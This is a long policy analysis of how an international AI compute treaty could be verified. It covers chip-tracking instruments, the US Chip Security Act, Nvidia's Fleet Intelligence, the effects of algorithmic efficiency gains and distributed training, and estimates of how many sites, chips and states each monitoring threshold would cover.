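Alarms could be very common if each chip reported for itself. If 1% of chips failed each year, a regime that covered all 20 million of the world's leading AI chips would have about 200,000 silent chips a year to explain, or nearly 550 a day. Inspectors could not visit for each one, so they would have to accept the operators' explanations and check broken chips in batches. But a state could then divert 5,000 chips and report them as broken, which would add only about nine days' worth of ordinary failures. To prevent this, inspectors would have to see the broken chips,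 as MIRI's draft requires, which would restore some of the work that the instruments removed.

Add-on processors would take a lot of work to install at the start. If a technician could fit 50 a day, which is only a guess, fitting one to every chip in the world's current stock would take about 400,000 technician-days. That is nearly three years' work for the resident inspectors in the 200-site example, and rival states would probably want their own people to watch. After that, factories could fit the devices to new chips. Repairs would still be awkward, because a technician who opened the case to make one might set off the alarm.

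A chip has to be found before it can be retrofitted. Scher and Thiergart would locate chips once, through owners' reports and physical inspections or through monitoring at the factories, and rely on instruments or cameras afterwards. Instruments could therefore replace most later visits, but not the first count. Smuggled chips are the hardest to bring under the regime, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 reached China in 2024 and 2025.

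### What the United States is trying

The closest thing to a real test is the American effort to stop exported chips from reaching China. When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said the technology to locate chips already existed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). By November, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

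Congress was still considering the bill and related measures on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

The Chip Security Act leaves open whether instruments or people do the checking. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Either periodic on-site audits or timed signals would qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an owner warned of an audit could rearrange the chips beforehand.

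Companies would do much of the routine work. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026), in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, report that chipmakers would have to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users. They say this could bring Nvidia new compliance costs.

The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, notes that under the bill's own text it cannot be read as requiring kill switches. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, wants to go further next year with a bill that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That would come closer to enforcement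 without inspection visits, but it would also give whoever issued the licences great power over other countries' data centres.

Accounts differ on whether the industry can meet chip-tracking requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

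Nvidia has since begun to require something similar. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025 to help customers manage their chips, can also help locate them. Each data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate. The software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia's verification server, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026).

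On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at all non-American "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. This is a substantial trial, but it covers only about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips.

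So far the software has not replaced inspectors. Nvidia will keep visiting customers to confirm that chips are where they should be. New American rules issued in November also require an export licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

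TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties, so it is also unclear what happens to a customer who does not cooperate. Earlier in November, when the software was compulsory only for Southeast Asian companies seeking official partner status, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An international inspectorate could not rely on data that owners can choose not to share.

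### Whether rival states could trust the instruments

American lawmakers and Nvidia want to catch smugglers, but under a treaty the violator could be a government with its own chip engineers and unlimited physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, and that such hardware would probably need significant research. It argues that software is still a cheap deterrent at large sites, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument when the adversary is a smuggler, but when it is a state, the argument depends on whether the thousandth key is as hard to extract as the first. If a laboratory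 could develop an extraction method once and repeat it easily, the number of chips would offer little protection, and inspectors would have to go back to opening server racks.

Who makes the instruments is a separate problem. A Chinese official has little reason to trust an American chip that reports to an American company's server, and Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. An American official would presumably distrust a Chinese device too. If only one side trusted an instrument, the other would still ask for inspectors.

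One answer is to keep the verification equipment outside the AI chips, where both sides can examine it. nacicankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, mostly agreed on a first version. The owner declares what its chips are doing. Inspectors check the declaration with devices added to the data centre, including taps that read its network traffic, and with a separate cluster that has very limited outside connections. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, and the devices can be retrofitted.

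But the equipment could create new security risks. A tap that can read a rival's network is a target for spies, and nacicankaya reports that the equipment may conflict with the encryption that the most secure data centres would need. The participants thought they could build representative small-scale demonstrations from off-the-shelf parts, and some planned to do so. But the field is short of money and skilled people, and nacicankaya describes a community working on treaty verification in mainland China as "essentially nonexistent", so for now Chinese engineers have almost no part in designing devices that their government would have to let into its data centres.

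## The case that the load outgrows any inspectorate

Inspectors and instruments both need a list of places to watch. The most pessimistic view is that this list will grow faster than any agency can hire and train people. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or H100e below which training runs are too small to police. Pessimists expect the compute needed for dangerous training runs to fall below that point.

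*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects the reasons for thinking the load will outgrow any inspectorate. Barnett works at MIRI and advocates keeping the option of a treaty open, and the paper warns states against waiting too long. It rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, presumably because no state can withdraw a training method that everyone already knows.

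### Training the same model with fewer chips

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. The best-known estimate, published by Ho and colleagues in 2024, covers language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold each year. For a training run of fixed length:

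chips needed after *t* years = chips needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^*t*

Scher and Thiergart's example uses the threefold rate, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need 10,000 ÷ 3², or about 1,100, in 2024.

Most newer estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post, found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The post's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The range is so wide partly because developers often don't publish how much computation they used and because tests of capability go out of date within a few years. Most estimates also miss gains from post-training, which is further training after the main run that teaches a model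 skills such as step-by-step reasoning.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training in its estimate of algorithmic progress. For each level of capability, it measured how quickly the least computation used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. At the median level, this minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average across levels gives a factor of about 60. But the paper's best estimate is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

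Commenters on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said the method seemed unreliable because its detailed results ranged from about 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. They also suspected that developers tune newer models to the tests. But one critic agreed that threefold was too low, and a sceptic's forecast for one capability level implied a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

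At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. It gives half the weight to the falling cost of running models, because it is about how much work AI researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. The combined rate is therefore a less direct guide to the cost of training.

The table recalculates the 10,000-chip example at each rate. The last column shows how long it would take until 16 H100s, the size threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, were enough for the same run.

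| Yearly gain | Who gives it | H100s needed after two years | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 1,600 | 7.0 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 100 | 2.8 |
| 20-fold | MIRI, expected rate | 25 | 2.1 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 3 | 1.6 |

Cheaper training also brings in more actors. At about $31,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s cost around $310 million, which few organisations could afford. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, that cuts the chip bill to about $20 million after two years. With a tenfold annual gain, it falls below $2 million, which a mid-sized company or a university could afford.

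The bottom rows probably overstate the danger for a regime that stops the most capable models from improving. MIRI's figures measure how quickly developers catch up to a level someone else has already reached. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. If a treaty stopped anyone from training stronger models, a hidden developer could quickly match the best existing ones but would have no stronger teacher to help it surpass them. The high rates therefore matter most if models at today's level are already dangerous, or if states sign a treaty only after someone has built a dangerous one.

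As training a dangerous model takes less compute, Barnett expects that a regime will have to lower its thresholds for both training runs and cluster size. Otherwise such a model could be trained below the training threshold even at a monitored site, or on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, Barnett thinks control through chips would probably be infeasible.

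### One training run in many buildings

Distributed training adds sites to inspect even if the total computation stays the same. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Inspectors who monitored only sites with more than 10,000 H100s would miss all 20. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30%.

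Each site typically holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange and merge their updates to keep the copies identical. If they do this after every step, they need very fast links. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains alone for 100 to 500 steps between exchanges, so the links can be much slower.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which many independent contributors pool their machines. Policy discussions often confuse the two.

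Leading companies already train models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has said how far apart the data centres were. Public estimates put an earlier Gemini run at 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, in an unknown number of buildings. These companies have excellent private networks. A state could also build such a network but might struggle to hide it.

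Decentralised runs are smaller. *INTELLECT-1 Release* announced a model with 10 billion parameters (the internal values adjusted during training), trained jointly by contributors around the world. It was ten times larger than the group's previous effort. Barnett cites Covenant-72B, a 2026 project in which participants on the open internet trained a model with 72 billion parameters without having to trust one another. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that such training was growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the frontier, but concluded that these groups are unlikely to gather a frontier-sized stock of chips this decade.

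Volunteers are therefore a smaller worry than a government that owns thousands of chips and uses the methods that volunteers and companies publish. Companies may improve those methods further for ordinary commercial reasons. Kryś and colleagues expect companies to move towards using several sites because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first.

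Efficiency gains and distributed training compound. After two years of threefold annual efficiency gains, the 100,000-chip run would need about 11,000 chips. If splitting it across 20 sites took 30% more chips, each site would need about 720. With tenfold annual gains, each would need about 65. Satellites and power monitoring are no use at that size, so the search would rely mostly on sales records, informants and visits.

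Barnett suggests that states could limit how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or ask internet providers to look for traffic that resembles a split training run. Intelligence agencies could also search for such runs directly. But a capable adversary might disguise the traffic, and training methods that exchange updates less often produce less of it to detect. States could also lower the size threshold again, but that would be more intrusive and add more clusters to the list.

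### Models that are already out

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs may run on only a few. The weights (the stored parameters) of the leading openly released models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a model of that size could fit on a cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

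This doesn't matter while the available models are safe, which is why the draft lets people keep using them. If someone released or stole a dangerous model, a regime built around large training runs would be watching the wrong activity. It would have to check what people ran on small clusters, either by detecting banned uses or by confirming that the chips ran only approved models. Scher and Thiergart point out that small models already run on laptops, so if one became a serious danger, the regime might have to cover laptops too.

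Developers make many copies of a model during training and save many intermediate versions, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Even an honest government that destroyed every copy could not prove it to a rival, so both governments would need lasting surveillance of anyone who might still have a copy.

Fine-tuning is a short extra training run that adapts an existing model. At the speeds MIRI's draft assumes, 16 H100s would reach the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on fine-tuning in about ten weeks. Inspectors would probably never see the run, because the rules don't cover clusters that small.

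### How many developers, and how soon

Assuming no treaty, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* how many released models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and how many will exceed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a Biden administration export rule. They projected the world's training compute, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023.

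About 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expect 165 by the end of 2028 (90% range: 103 to 306). Only two had passed 10^26 FLOP, and the forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 (45 to 148). The number of models above 10^25 would grow by nearly 60% a year, and the number above 10^26 would nearly triple each year. If an inspectorate's work grew in proportion, its staff would have to grow at the same pace.

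These are counts of models, and one company may release several. The database also favours well-known models, so it probably misses many that are far below the largest. Kumar and Manning give only a rough upper bound on the number of developers. If the year's largest run used half of all training compute, at most two developers could train at that scale; if it used 5%, up to 20 could. They expect more companies to train at the largest scales, whereas Belfield expects rising costs to keep the number small.

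Under a relative threshold, the forecast number of models barely grows. If the rules covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the computation of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new ones each year through 2028. Whether the load outgrows an inspectorate therefore depends heavily on whether models become dangerous at a fixed level of computation or at a level that rises with the largest runs.

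Whether the load outgrows an inspectorate also depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. In a fast takeoff, the leaders pull away from other developers, so a regime has few to watch, but it would have little time to recruit and train inspectors and agree on access. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that some technical verification measures might take around a year to put in place, which could be longer than a fast takeoff lasts. A slow takeoff gives an agency years to hire, but followers would use those years to reach the leaders' earlier level on far fewer chips. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100s today would need ten in three years.

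Tadepalli's results suggest that takeoff speed and falling training costs are linked. The paper models a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough. It also requires efficiency to grow faster than research effort, and this condition is the closer call:

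efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Any value above 1 is enough. The equivalent figure for taking over tasks is 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases, though he warns against reading that share as a probability. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

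If this is right, slow efficiency gains would help an inspectorate, because takeoff would probably be slower and thresholds could stay where they were for longer. Fast gains would do the opposite, and the small number of developers in a fast takeoff would then be less reassuring, since anyone who stole or copied the leaders' methods could follow them with few chips. The link is loose, though, because Tadepalli mainly measures the cost of running models and leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments and training.

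### Watching only the leaders, or slowing the research

One reply to the pessimists is that better algorithms help everybody, so whoever has the most chips should still have the most capable models. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. A regime aimed at the most advanced AI at any given time may need to watch only the actors with the most computing power.

Some evidence suggests that the largest developers gain more from algorithmic progress than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer model designs at different scales. For tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for models in general. But the experiments went no higher than about 10^18 FLOP, so their results for large models are extrapolations. The small gain at 10^16 FLOP is also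 little reassurance about a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which would work at a far larger scale.

The performance effect supports a regime that lets leading developers continue under supervision much more strongly than one that stops them. Under MIRI's ban at 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally stay ahead of a cheater, so a secret run slightly above the limit could produce the most capable model in the world. Supervising only the leading developers also does little about harms that begin at a fixed level of capability. If a model that helps novices make biological weapons later becomes cheap to train, a stronger model elsewhere doesn't remove the danger.

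The other reply is to slow the efficiency gains themselves. MIRI's draft tries to do this by banning research on better training algorithms. Barnett thinks a restriction of this kind would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. The ban may be easier to verify because few researchers can advance the frontier, so recruiting them for a secret programme might expose it. But researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors. Once AI systems can do the research, inspectors would learn much less from interviewing human researchers.

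How well a ban would work depends partly on what causes the gains. Epoch AI argues that much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data, on which companies spend billions of dollars. A ban that covered only algorithms would not stop that progress. But some of the measured gains may come from a few older inventions that work better in larger runs. If so, a treaty limit on the size of training runs would by itself slow the gains, and the table's higher rates would not continue.

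Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many agreements on AI, given strong political will and, for most methods, years of research first. They also expect verification to require more monitoring over time, because of the same efficiency gains and distributed training that worry the pessimists. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about whether better instruments and wider access to sites can keep up with that growth.

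Barnett proposes that governments act before a treaty exists to limit the number of sites inspectors would have to cover. Most computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Barnett would have governments restrict direct chip sales to small buyers and steer those buyers towards renting from large cloud companies. A university could then use a hundred chips without becoming another site to inspect. Nobody knows how much spread would be too much, so Barnett thinks governments should start before there is a clear warning.

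## How many sites, chips and states each threshold would cover

Whether a regime could keep up with the spread that worries Barnett depends on how many sites and states it would have to cover. There is no official count, so any estimate has to start from the world's stock of AI chips.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates the stock of AI chips from chipmakers' accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, it put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and says the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI later estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running, assuming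 chips start running three months after sale.

The stock has grown a lot since then. Total capacity rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to ixbt.com's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's data. Half a year at that rate gives:

20 million × 2.6^½ ≈ 32 million H100e sold by mid-2026

Quarterly sales give nearly the same answer. The gap between 16 and 20 million implies sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter. The next two quarters would then add about 5 million and 6.3 million, bringing the total to 31 million. Both calculations use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement checks only the arithmetic. If installation takes a quarter, about 32 million H100e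 were running at the end of September 2026, and the estimates below use that number.

The total is uncertain. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, or 1.5 times in either direction. If the world total were equally uncertain, it could be anywhere from 21 million to 48 million, though errors for different chipmakers probably cancel out to some extent. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Its total covers only the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which biases it downward, and includes retired chips, which biases it upward. Epoch AI thinks retirements matter little because most of the stock is recent.

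Sales growth has slowed from roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 83 million H100e by September 2027 and over 200 million by September 2028. At that rate, the stock would grow more than sixfold during two years of treaty negotiations.

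Many newer chips count as more than one H100e, so a chip register would probably have fewer than 32 million entries. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. If the whole stock averaged 2.5 H100e per chip, it would contain about 13 million chips. The real number is probably higher, because many older chips are weaker. Koopmanschap and Barten report a total of 20.2 million chips, but this matches Epoch AI's end-2025 estimate in H100e, so the number of physical chips at that date was probably lower.

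The choice of unit also affects what a threshold covers. A new Epoch AI index, described in the ixbt.com report, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips. By that measure, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in the same year (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while raw operations grew 2.6-fold. One Nvidia GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 on this index, but a much smaller advantage in raw operations. The index describes potential capacity, and in a test with the Kimi K3 model the GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted. Still, a threshold set in raw operations would increasingly understate what small clusters of new chips can do with a finished model.

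### Who owns and uses the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are the five largest "hyperscalers", companies that run enormous data centres for cloud and internet services. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership has therefore become more concentrated, as Belfield's argument would predict. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 78% also includes other named owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists xAI as the only frontier AI developer among the owners it tracks.

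Epoch AI gives a central estimate and a 90% interval for each owner. It warns that two owners' intervals can overlap even when one is clearly ahead, because both include the same uncertainty about the total number of chips. Owners' shares are therefore more certain than the absolute numbers.

Five leading AI developers together used an estimated 38% of the AI compute operating worldwide in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100 equivalents that month (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), Google DeepMind 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55), Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72), Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64) and SpaceXAI 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70). These add up to about 6.1 million of the 16 million then running. A regime that monitored only these five developers would leave out more than 60%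 of operating AI compute, much of which does other work, such as choosing adverts and recommending videos.

Estimates of China's compute depend on which chips are counted. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million H100e leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. That figure is based on the supply of chips. A companion article estimated the total from what China's AI models would need and reached nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident of it only to within an order of magnitude. The rented chips belong on another state's inspection list because they are in data centres outside China.

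### A ceiling on the number of sites

The stock sets a limit on how many sites could exceed any size threshold:

maximum number of sites = total H100e ÷ size threshold

With the January figure of 15 million H100e, there could be at most 150 sites above 100,000 H100e, 1,500 above 10,000, 15,000 above 1,000 and about 940,000 above 16, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. With 32 million, the maximums are 320, 3,200, 32,000 and 2 million.

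The true numbers must be much lower, because owners would reach the limit only by dividing all the world's chips into sites that just exceed the threshold. Some sites are far larger. The largest AI data centre had 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, the largest now has roughly a million H100e, as many as ten sites of 100,000. Other chips are in clusters below the threshold.

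The world also has too few data centres today for 32,000 sites above 1,000 H100e to exist. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, 45% of the world total. That implies about 12,000 data centres of all kinds worldwide, many of which hold few or no AI chips.

At the lowest threshold, though, the limit may be too low, because Epoch AI counts only specialised AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming graphics cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. About 50 of these cards, which anyone can buy in shops, would exceed 16 H100e. If the rules covered clusters of gaming cards, inspectors would have to look for them in places that don't appear in records of AI chip sales.

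### Estimating the real number

A better estimate needs an assumption about how chips are divided among sites. Scher and colleagues used the Pareto distribution behind their timetable, which they fitted to data from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, who compiled a list of 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. With an upper limit on size, the formula is:

number of sites above size *s* = *C* × (1/*s*^α − 1/*M*^α)

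Here *M* is the size of the largest site, *C* is a constant that makes the total 32 million H100e, and the exponent α controls how much more common sites become as they get smaller. Without the limit *M*, an exponent of 1 or less would imply an infinite amount of compute. The calculations below assume a largest site of 1 million H100e and a smallest cluster of 10, slightly more than one server with eight H100s.

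With an exponent of 1, each of the five tenfold ranges of site size between 10 and 1 million H100e contains the same amount of compute, 6.4 million H100e. Sites between 100,000 and 1 million H100e would average about 256,000, so there would be 25 of them. The next range down would have 250 sites averaging about 25,600. Each tenfold cut in the threshold therefore adds about ten times as many sites as the one before, but the same 6.4 million H100e.

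The caption to Scher and colleagues' chart gives the distribution and the data but not the exponent, which can be estimated from a newer count. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about 160,000 H100e each. If these are the 86 largest sites, an exponent of about 0.85 fits best. It would give them 45% of the total, compared with 30% for an exponent of 1 and 59% for 0.7. If Epoch AI has missed some of the largest sites, the top 86 hold more than 44% and the exponent is lower.

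| Size threshold (H100e) | Ceiling | Sites if α = 0.7 | Sites if α = 0.85 | Sites if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 320 | 57 | 42 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 3,200 | 340 | 340 | 275 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,800 | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| 100 | 320,000 | 8,900 | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| 16 | 2 million | 32,000 | 82,000 | 174,000 |

The estimated number of sites above 10,000 H100e hardly depends on the Pareto exponent, so an inspectorate for large sites could plan its work with some confidence, at least if the Pareto curve is roughly right. The estimate for sites above MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e ranges from 30,000 to 170,000 depending on the exponent, so a regime at that threshold would be harder to plan.

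With the exponent of 0.85, each tenfold cut in the threshold multiplies the number of sites by about seven and brings in less compute than the cut before. Lowering it from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e adds about 2,100 sites and 18% of the world's compute. Lowering it again to 100 adds another 15,000 sites and 13%, and going from 100 to 16 adds 65,000 sites and 7%. The smallest clusters hold so little compute per site that inspecting them is worthwhile only if a cluster of that size can be used for something dangerous, which depends on the training threshold and on how quickly algorithms improve.

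A threshold of 1,000 H100e would leave about 22% of the chip stock, or 6.9 million H100e, outside the rules. That is about four times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, though it would be spread across tens of thousands of small clusters.

On these estimates, the expectation in MIRI's draft that most chips would come under monitoring quickly is reasonable if the exponent is 0.85, because the sites due on day 1 would hold 61% of the world's compute. If the exponent is 1, those sites would hold 40%, and most chips would not be under monitoring until day 10.

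Pilz and colleagues' list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's 86 sites are probably nearly all above 10,000 H100e, so the figures for thresholds of 100 and 16 H100e are extrapolated far below anything outsiders have counted. The curve also counts clusters, while a regime would count buildings. About 17,000 clusters above 100 H100e would outnumber the world's data centres, so many must share a building or sit in the server rooms of universities and companies. Shared buildings would mean fewer sites to visit, but server rooms in ordinary offices would be harder to find.

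Other assumptions matter less. Doubling the size of the largest site to 2 million H100e lowers the number of sites above 10,000 H100e by about a tenth. All the counts are proportional to the world stock, so a true stock of 21 million H100e would cut them by a third, and 48 million would raise them by half.

Growth in the stock of AI compute matters more over the life of a treaty. If every existing site expanded in step with the stock, the number of sites above 10,000 H100e would rise from 340 to about 770 in a year. If owners instead built more sites of today's sizes, it would rise to about 880. Either way, the agency would have to more than double its inspections every year or raise its size threshold, even if algorithms did not improve. Companies are building larger sites, and the size of the largest doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. This is faster than the stock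 is growing, so the number of sites should be closer to 770.

### How many states and firms

Epoch AI uses customs records and data on China's own production to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18%, or about 5.8 million H100 equivalents of the current stock, is in all other countries. A US-China agreement that covered only the two countries' own territory would therefore reach about 82% of the world's AI compute.

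If sites were divided among countries in the same proportions, about eight of the 42 sites above 100,000 H100e would be outside the United States and China. Even if each were in a different country, no more than ten states would host such a site. China's share of these sites may be smaller than its share of compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest. If Colossus 2 has about a million H100e, Horinger has around 70,000, which is below the threshold.

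About 60 of the 340 sites above 10,000 H100e would be in other countries. If each host country had two to six of them, they would be spread across 10 to 30 states. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*, a Croatian magazine article based on Epoch AI's data, counts 496 large clusters in the ten leading countries. It puts their capacity at 79 million H100e, which is more than twice the world's stock, so the figure must include planned sites. The article is therefore a weak source for current numbers but a useful sign of where growth is going. The ten countries include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have few but very powerful clusters.

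The Top500 ranking of supercomputers is the closest thing to a worldwide list of smaller clusters. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) finds 56 countries on it, with the top four holding 74% of the listed capacity in 2023. The list is an imperfect guide because owners choose whether to submit their machines, and many of those listed do physics or weather forecasting rather than AI. But a country that can run a listed supercomputer can probably also run a cluster of 1,000 H100e, so 56 is a reasonable first guess for the number of states that threshold would cover.

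Small clusters are probably spread more evenly across countries than total compute, because the American share of the total includes most of the giant sites. A university, bank or ministry in almost any country could afford 16 H100s. At MIRI's threshold, a regime would probably have to deal with most of the world's governments, many of which would have only a handful of covered clusters.

Cloud companies operate chips outside their home countries. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud business has 62 regions and more than 200 data centres. A region is a group of nearby data centres. One country can have several regions, and not all regions have large AI clusters, but a single American firm could still have to answer to dozens of governments for its clusters.

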